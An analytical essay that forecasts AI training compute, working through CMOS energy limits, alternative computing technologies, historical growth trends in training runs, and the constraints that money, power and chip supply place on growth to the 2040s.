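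Cannell's best defence was that his model correctly predicts the capacitance of real wires, the amount of charge they take up per volt. But the energy needed to charge a wire also rises with the square of the voltage, and designers may be able to lower the voltage. The contest's organiser, who described himself as a layman, was initially sympathetic to Cannell but concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid". Moving bits still takes a lot of energy, but there is no known minimum close to the amount used today.

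### The limit for CMOS

Ege Erdil, one of the contest's three winners, is also a co-author of the CMOS paper, which turns these disputed quantities into explicit ranges. Ho and colleagues considered a future chip that performs 4-bit operations and wastes as little energy as possible. The energy per operation is the sum of a cost for transistors and a cost for wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the voltage. The paper uses a separate symbol for the number of wires but gives it the same range as the number of switches.

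| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Published estimates for reliable switches |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors; the low end assumes that a tenth of them switch, the high end adds tenfold overhead |
| Capacitance of wires | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | Today's value, unchanged since at least 2007, and an optimistic tenfold reduction |
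| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today; the theoretical minimum of 0.036 V is unrealistic for complex logic |

The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate. An operation takes 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and charging the wires takes another 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Logic and wiring therefore use about the same energy, and together they allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

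Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times, allowing for unknown correlations between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, half the rough answer, because the two energy requirements usually differ in a random draw and the larger one then makes up most of the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% runs from about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁶, a 200-fold range. Ho and colleagues aim only for accuracy to within an order of magnitude.

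The model leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. The paper argues that modern transistors leak so little that this hardly matters, as long as the voltage stays high enough. That condition conflicts somewhat with the low end of the voltage range, because other researchers have found that leakage makes voltages below roughly 0.2 volts counterproductive. Going from 0.6 to 0.2 volts would still cut the energy used by the wiring ninefold.

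### Headroom in each number format

A 4-bit limit can't be compared directly with a chip's 16-bit efficiency. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a multiplier does. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹², so the limit is about 207 times higher.

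The next table extends the same rule to 8 bits and to Nvidia's B300, using dense peak speeds.

| Format | Central limit (FLOP/J) | Headroom above the H100 | Headroom above the B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207× | 144× |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 415× | 287× |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | – | 369× |

Shorter formats have more headroom because the limit quadruples each time the number of bits halves, while a chip's peak speed has usually only doubled. The B300's peak speed more than doubles from 8 to 4 bits, so its headroom grows less than usual.

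In 16-bit arithmetic, a hundredfold gain over the H100 by 2043 means reaching about half the central estimate of the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, the probability that the limit is at least a hundredfold above the H100 is about 67%. Engineers might also not reach the limit in time, so anyone who accepts the model and measures in BF16 should put the hundredfold forecast below 67%, unless they expect a different technology to replace CMOS. porby's forecast of 70% is slightly above that bound.

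The squared rule probably underestimates the 16-bit limit, because the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its length. If the total energy grew in proportion to length, the 16-bit headroom would be about 830-fold.

Memory is a larger problem, and it could make the estimated limit too high rather than too low. The model assumes that the short wires inside an arithmetic unit are representative of the whole chip. By the paper's figures, reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules today. At that rate, fetching one 4-bit number on a chip at the 4-bit limit would use as much energy as 94,000 operations, compared with about 110 16-bit operations for fetching a 16-bit number on the H100. Unless memory also becomes far more efficient, a chip could get close to the limit only on work that reuses each value an enormous number of times.

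#### Slowing down before the limit

Progress may slow well before it reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes a simple rule for this:

growth rate = starting rate × (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H_0)

H is the current hardware performance per dollar, H_0 is the starting level, and H_max is the limit. When H is halfway from H_0 to H_max on a logarithmic scale, its growth rate is half what it was at the start.

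Under the same rule, energy efficiency grows only 46-fold in twenty years, assuming 207-fold headroom and a starting rate of 40% a year, the pace of leading chips. Without a limit, it would grow 837-fold. A hundredfold gain would require a starting rate of about 70% a year. If training moves from FP8 on the H100 to FP4, the headroom rises to about 1,660-fold and the gain to about 83-fold.

Epoch AI chose this rule as a flexible way to build in a limit, and it doesn't follow from transistor physics. Engineers might keep up the old pace until shortly before the limit, and the hundredfold gain would then still fit. But a ceiling only twice as high as the target leaves little time for a slowdown.

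#### Cost per operation

A limit on energy efficiency eventually caps performance per dollar too. Ho and colleagues compare the $30,000 price of an H100 with the roughly $3,000 of electricity it uses over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the same chip were free, computing would be only about 11 times cheaper. If chips were free and also reached the efficiency limit for 16-bit operations, the total cost per operation would fall about 2,200-fold. Cannell's hundredfold gain per dollar is well within that, even if electricity gets no cheaper.

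### A plateau in transistor size

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) estimated a limit on speed instead of energy. It started with 21 features that might explain the speed of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features, transistor size and the number of cores, accounted for almost all the progress in FP32 arithmetic without tensor cores.

The model extends the past trends in transistor size and core count until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at between about 0.7 nm, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and 3 nm. Designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until a core becomes too small to work well. The smallest ratio in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning had at least about 2.4 million. In a thousand simulations, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. GPU speed levels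 off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Chips have now reached the bottom of that range. The H100's ordinary FP32 speed is 67 TFLOP/s, and Nvidia lists about 130 TFLOP/s (1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) for Rubin. That is an increase of 18% a year over four years, even with twice as many large dies per package. At this pace Nvidia would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2038, later than the model's plateau. Progress in ordinary FP32 has been slow, but the prediction could still prove right or wrong.

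The slow progress is weak evidence for the model's explanation, because Nvidia has also been giving more of each chip to tensor cores and shorter number formats. The physical argument also has a problem, because the model treats the names of process nodes as transistor sizes. At the "3 nm" node, transistor gates are 48 nm apart, and Ho and colleagues cite an industry projection of 38 nm for 2037. If transistors stop shrinking around 2030, the reason will probably be cost or manufacturing difficulty, since they will still be much larger than atoms. Epoch AI also left out 3D designs and assumed that miniaturisation would not slow before reaching its limit.

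The forecast plateau was for a number format that was already wrong for AI. The H100, released the same year as the forecast, had a 16-bit tensor speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at the top of the predicted range. Rubin's dense FP4 speed is 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 35 times the top of the range. Even when each operation is weighted by its number of bits, Rubin's speed is more than four times the top of the range.

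### What might lie beyond CMOS

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far chips could improve if they weren't tied to today's technology. The paper, from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses about 8 bits, which the paper rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. By the paper's estimate, today's chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three million.

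Davidson and colleagues' figure for today's chips is closer to the B300's FP4 efficiency than to its FP8 efficiency of 4.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. With the FP8 figure, the gap between today's chips and the physical limit is about seven million-fold. This is similar to porby's 2.2 million because both calculations use the same method and guess the number of erased bits, so neither independently supports the other. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and for the current kind of chip they use Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency can improve about 200-fold.

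The CMOS limit is about 15,000 times lower than the Landauer limit, and the difference is the product of three factors. By Forethought's reasoning, a 4-bit operation erases about five bits, while in the middle of the CMOS model's ranges it takes 300 switches, 60 times as many. Each switch uses 60 times the Landauer minimum energy, mainly for reliability. The wires and the spread of the estimates add another factor of about four. A machine could operate between the two limits only if it switched less often, used less energy per switch or didn't erase its bits.

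#### Analog computing

An analog chip can multiply by storing a weight as the conductance of a small device and applying a voltage to it. The resulting current is the product of the conductance and the voltage, so the chip doesn't need a digital multiplier. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up by themselves. In principle, this lets the chip multiply matrices using very little energy. Keeping the weights where they are used also avoids most data movement.

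Noise limits how much energy analog computing can save. A signal carried by n electrons fluctuates by roughly √n, so it can distinguish only about √n levels. A precision of b bits therefore needs about 2²ᵇ electrons, and each extra bit quadruples the energy. Cannell used this reasoning to estimate about 10⁻¹⁵ joules for an 8-bit analog multiplication, which is no better than the central CMOS limit of 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. At 4 bits, the same rule gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 50 times less than the CMOS limit. This estimate leaves out the energy used by wires and by the circuits that convert signals between analog and digital form, so the real advantage would be smaller.

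Existing analog hardware is well short of these figures. In 2023, IBM researchers reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule from an analog chip running speech-recognition models. The B300 reaches about the same efficiency at its peak FP4 speed. IBM's chip used an older manufacturing process, so analog designs have room to improve, but most of the work has been on running trained models. Training is harder because it requires many tiny changes to the weights.

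#### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy per operation. Reversible circuits also try to recover the energy that ordinary circuits throw away. Charging a wire abruptly wastes ½CV², where C is now the wire's total capacitance. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t wastes only about

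(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance. If t is 100 times RC, the loss is 2% of the abrupt one.

Halving the energy lost in a reversible chip makes it run half as fast, so a company would need twice as many circuits to do the same amount of computing. At the H100's prices, it would spend another $30,000 on chips to save about $1,500 of electricity over five years. Reversible chips will make commercial sense only if silicon becomes much cheaper compared with power, or if companies can't get more power at any reasonable price.

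Reversible computing is still at the stage of small test chips. Vaire Computing, a British start-up, tested one in 2025 that recovered part of the energy its circuits used. The company was aiming for a processor for running AI models in 2027. The AI chips that companies bought in large numbers in 2026 were all conventional digital CMOS. porby gave an 85% chance that reversible computing would become a product by 2100, but his forecast for 2043 doesn't depend on it.

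## From one chip to a training run

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the only factor in training compute that depends on the chip alone, so a forecast about chips covers just one part of a forecast about training compute.

### Two ways to estimate a run

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, is a convenient example because its creators published enough detail to calculate its compute in two ways. OpenAI did both in *AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two Nvidia gaming cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%. With 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, the identity gives

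2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 0.33 × 475,200 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the network needs. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image, and each pair is two operations. Working out the corrections to the weights takes about twice as much work as making the prediction, so the total is three times the prediction alone. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

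(1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 × (0.75 × 10⁹) × 2 × 3 = 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably because of rounding. The 2 × 3 is the same factor of six as in the approximation for language models. That approximation applies to dense models, which use every weight for every token. For a model that uses only some of its weights at a time, the weight count should include only the active ones.

The two methods don't always agree this well. For a Google project that used 800 GPUs for four weeks to search for good network designs, their estimates differ by about 40%. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

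The same arithmetic works for a modern run such as that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the number of weights and the size of the dataset, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used 16,384 H100s, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Their combined peak speed in BF16 is 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so the run would take 27 days at full speed, or 81 days at a utilisation of one third.

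Llama 3.1 405B, released twelve years after AlexNet, therefore used about 76 million times as much compute. If both runs had the same utilisation, the number of chips accounts for a factor of 8,192, the speed of each chip for 626 and the length of the run for about 15. Better engineering explains only part of the factor of 626, since an H100 draws far more power than a 2010 gaming card and the comparison switches from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

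### Fivefold growth a year

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. At 5× a year, training compute grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years, whereas porby expected chips to take about twenty years to improve that much.

"Frontier" here means the largest models by training compute, which aren't always the most capable. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out, and found that the estimated growth rate depends on which models and years the fit includes.

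| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
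| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The 9.5× rate mostly reflects language models catching up with the largest game-playing and vision systems. Language models started out much smaller, and their growth slowed once they reached the frontier around 2020. DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which play the board game Go, were so large for 2017 that including them makes growth look faster before that year and slower after it.

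As a test, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 5× a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's separate estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The test is partly circular, because the fits that produced the 4× and 5× rates already included GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 supported growth rates from 3.2× a year for notable models to 6.9× for the largest ones. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a wide range that includes the separate estimate.

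#### Estimating closed models

Most leading developers no longer publish the number of weights, the amount of data or the hardware behind their models. For some of these models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks.

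When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and up to about 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, because their scores no longer depend on training compute in the same way. In Epoch AI's database, a record labeled "confident" should be right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30.

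Two estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ by a factor of nearly five. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, marked as low precision. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes a cluster of about 100,000 H100s and estimates possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Errors of this size affect the trend less than they affect the estimate for any one model. If every recent estimate were wrong by a factor of 2.2 in the same direction, a growth rate measured at 5× per year over five years would really be 4.3× or 5.9×. That range is about as wide as the published interval.

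The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which means growth of 4.2× a year between the two. Epoch AI's list predates its newest data-centre figures, so its database may now include a larger run. Developers may also have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. If growth had continued at 5× a year, the largest run by November 2026 would use more than eight times Grok 4's compute.

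### More chips, longer runs and better chips

To find out where the growth came from, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each part of the identity, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest when they came out. Training compute for this group grew by about 4.2× a year, so the table breaks down that rate rather than the fivefold rate for language models.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share on a logarithmic scale |
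|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | – |

The three rates multiply to only 3.6×. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. Utilisation may account for some of the shortfall. It rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

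The split hardly changes if the analysis starts in 2017 or 2019, though chips improve faster in the data starting in 2017, at 1.6× a year. Among the five largest models alone, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth instead of 40%.

Individual generations can differ considerably from the average. According to the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, the 100,000-H100 clusters of 2024 had about four times as many chips as GPT-4's cluster, and each chip was more than three times as fast. Estimated compute per run rose about as much as total cluster speed, so longer runs contributed almost nothing to the increase.

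Growth from longer runs is also the most likely to end soon. Epoch AI later estimated that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and argued that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and may finish with a better model. On the current trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

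#### The same split in money

Costs provide a rough check on the role of better chips. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5× a year. If compute grows 5× a year, then

5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43

so each dollar buys about 43% more training compute every year. That falls between the 37% and 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured for chip price-performance. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence. With compute growth anywhere between 4× and 6×, the quotient ranges from 1.14 to 1.71.

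On these figures, spending accounts for about 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale and performance per dollar for 22%. Over the 2.9 years in which compute grows a hundredfold, spending rises 36-fold and performance per dollar 2.8-fold. The hundredfold increase would take 3.7 years if only spending kept growing, at 3.5× a year, and about 13 years if only performance per dollar kept improving, at 43% a year.

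Progress in chips therefore makes little difference to training compute over the next few years if spending keeps growing at this pace. It matters much more over twenty years, because spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for that long.

### The 3.4-month doubling

*AI and Compute* was the first widely read attempt to measure this trend. Amodei and Hernandez argued that the compute used to train a single model was more likely to indicate how powerful the best models were than the speed of one GPU or the capacity of the largest data centre. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Their fit gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year.

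OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the growth eventually, but noted that the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It concluded that the trend could continue for several more years.

#### Carey on cost and Garfinkel on returns

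AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), by Ryan Carey, estimated how long spending could keep up with the growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of a unit of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. He set the spending ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the share he said the country had spent on the Manhattan Project. That ceiling is 20,000 times AlphaGo Zero's cost, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, so AI Impacts concluded that the trend could last five to six years at most. Private companies would have to stop sooner. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post about the debate, estimates that companies the size of Google or Amazon could sustain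 the trend for about two and a half years.

Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but he had calculated only the latest date at which growth could slow down. Companies slowed down long before their spending reached his ceiling. Even Grok 4 cost only around $500 million to train, a four-hundredth of the amount he allowed for.

Many readers had taken the trend as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, then a colleague of Carey's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that it could just as easily mean the opposite. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, each increase in compute was worth less than they had assumed. He added that growth this fast was harder to sustain, so progress would probably slow soon.

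*On AI and Compute* replies that nobody can measure the capability of AI systems precisely, so the surprise about compute could also mean that the systems were better than people had realised. It also says that faster growth brings forward the date when AI systems use as much compute as a human brain, however much progress compute has produced so far. The second point matters only to people who base their forecasts on such a threshold. For someone who extrapolates from visible progress, Garfinkel's argument seems right, since learning that this progress took more compute than they thought is no reason to expect more progress.

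His prediction of an early slowdown was partly right. Compute growth fell from more than tenfold a year to four- or fivefold, but that was still fast enough to make GPT-3 and GPT-4 possible.

#### What the first fit got wrong

Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. For Grok 4, the same projection is too high by a factor of about 70,000.

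Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), compared with 15 in the original fit. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose training compute doubled about every 10 months, though they weren't confident that this group was distinct.

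When they restricted their data to the period Amodei and Hernandez had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the original calculation was fine for its period. But the 95% interval was 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months they found for the longer period. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 200,000 if it doubles every 3.4 months and about 1,500 if it doubles every 5.7 months, so a forecaster who took the original 3.4 months at face value was ignoring a very large uncertainty.

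Sevilla and colleagues give two possible explanations for the steep early trend. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or companies such as DeepMind may have started a new class of expensive projects, so that the original fit drew one line from ordinary models in 2012 to exceptional ones in 2017. They prefer the second because the large projects cost so much more than earlier ones.

Both are compatible with a simpler cause, that each company could move from a couple of GPUs to hundreds only once. This would explain why growth slowed so far below Carey's ceiling. According to OpenAI, most researchers before 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few had the infrastructure to train on more. A large company could move to hundreds quickly and cheaply. Epoch AI similarly suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the compute already available. Runs above roughly 10²² FLOP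 needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and Sevilla and colleagues also mention the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022.

### GPT-5 and the meaning of "training compute"

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. By that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out a few months earlier.

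Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In the second, post-training, developers teach it to be useful, and since about September 2024 much of this has been reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Before then, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

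Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training.

OpenAI could in theory have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, problems to train on, or spare compute for experiments, and larger models need more of all three. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. So it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that model in August 2025.

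Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, it could keep growing only if total training compute grew too. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

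The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which are not necessarily the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute.

#### What the total leaves out

Training compute normally means the compute used in the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, which now use more compute than the run itself. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, according to press reports summarised by Epoch AI. It spent about $5 billion on research compute, including final runs, in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

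Researchers haven't always agreed on what to count as part of a training run. *AI and Compute* counts Google's search for network designs as one system, although it involved training 12,800 separate networks. A modern developer who tested 12,800 small models before a large run would probably not count them toward that run's compute.

Reinforcement learning makes the counting harder, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six more. If a developer generates four answers of equal length to each problem and trains on only one, the total is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per weight for each token the model learns from. The usual formula counts only the six operations for training, so it would miss more than half of the compute. The hardware identity still works, but generating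 text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so an estimate that assumes normal utilisation will be too high.

Epoch AI also asks whether a smaller model's compute total should include the compute that trained a larger model, if the larger model wrote training examples for the smaller one. AlphaGo Zero was an early case of the same difficulty. It used most of its compute to produce data by playing games against itself, which is one reason Epoch AI leaves it out of its preferred trend.

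## Projecting training compute to the mid-2040s

At 5× a year, training compute would grow by a factor of 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, in twenty years. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run would reach 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Even on chips at the central estimate of the CMOS limit for 4-bit arithmetic, that run would need about 17,000 times the world's current annual energy use. The trend would become unaffordable much sooner. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year, and at that pace they would rise from $500 million for a run in 2025 to more than the world's annual economic output by about 2035.

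A twenty-year projection has to include estimates of when growth in money, power, chips and data will slow. There is also a limit on how fast a single training run can go.

### Money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Only part of this spending goes to training, since the companies also run finished models, rent out servers and, in Amazon's case, build warehouses.

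The four companies now spend almost all the cash from their businesses on these assets. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion in cash on them and took in $498 billion from operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, this spending equaled 64% of operating cash flow. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies puts the figure at 41% for 2023 and had projected 92% for 2026.

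Epoch AI had fitted trends to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This happened at about the projected time. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during that quarter, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

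Further growth at this pace depends on borrowing or selling shares. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet expects to spend much more in 2027, but Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

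Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of that debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without the guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next few years, but the evidence comes from one fast-growing company in a good market, and a general downturn would also hurt the guarantors.

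Forecasters have recently been too cautious about spending. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). But spending can't grow 70% a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $730 billion in 2026 to about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current US GDP.

### Power

The largest AI data centres now need about a gigawatt (GW), the output of a large nuclear reactor. The power demand of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, by about 2034 one site would use as much electricity as the United States now generates, an average of 477 GW.

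Grids can't add power that quickly. In a 2024 study of whether training could keep growing 4× a year until 2030, Epoch AI noted that the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took about five years to build. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster, had about 5 GW in total and might have 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI considered 2 to 5 GW feasible for a single training site by then.

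A developer can get more power by splitting a run across several sites. The study's central estimate for this works as follows:

- US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW and could reach 90 GW by 2030, at 15% growth a year.
- Ordinary uses would need about 60 GW of that, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
- The largest developer might control a third of the AI share and use 80% of its capacity for one run, or about 8 GW.

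The allowance for ordinary uses is a guess about priorities, and companies could shift some of that power to AI if it paid better. Supply could also grow faster. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, reports that he thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year with gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades.

Over twenty years, the main constraints on power are cost and planning. Epoch AI estimates that a developer who commits three to five years ahead can build new gas or solar supply, and that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs it powers. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive puts the full cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at up to $50 billion.

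### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI says these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter ending in July 2026.

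Supply can still jump. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips are faster, the total computing power shipped grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

If the largest runs grow 5× a year and new chip capacity only 2.5×, each run has to use a larger share of the chips or last longer. Leading developers have been gaining share. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a share can't exceed 100%, and runs much longer than nine months are uneconomic, so the largest training run can't grow faster than chip production indefinitely.

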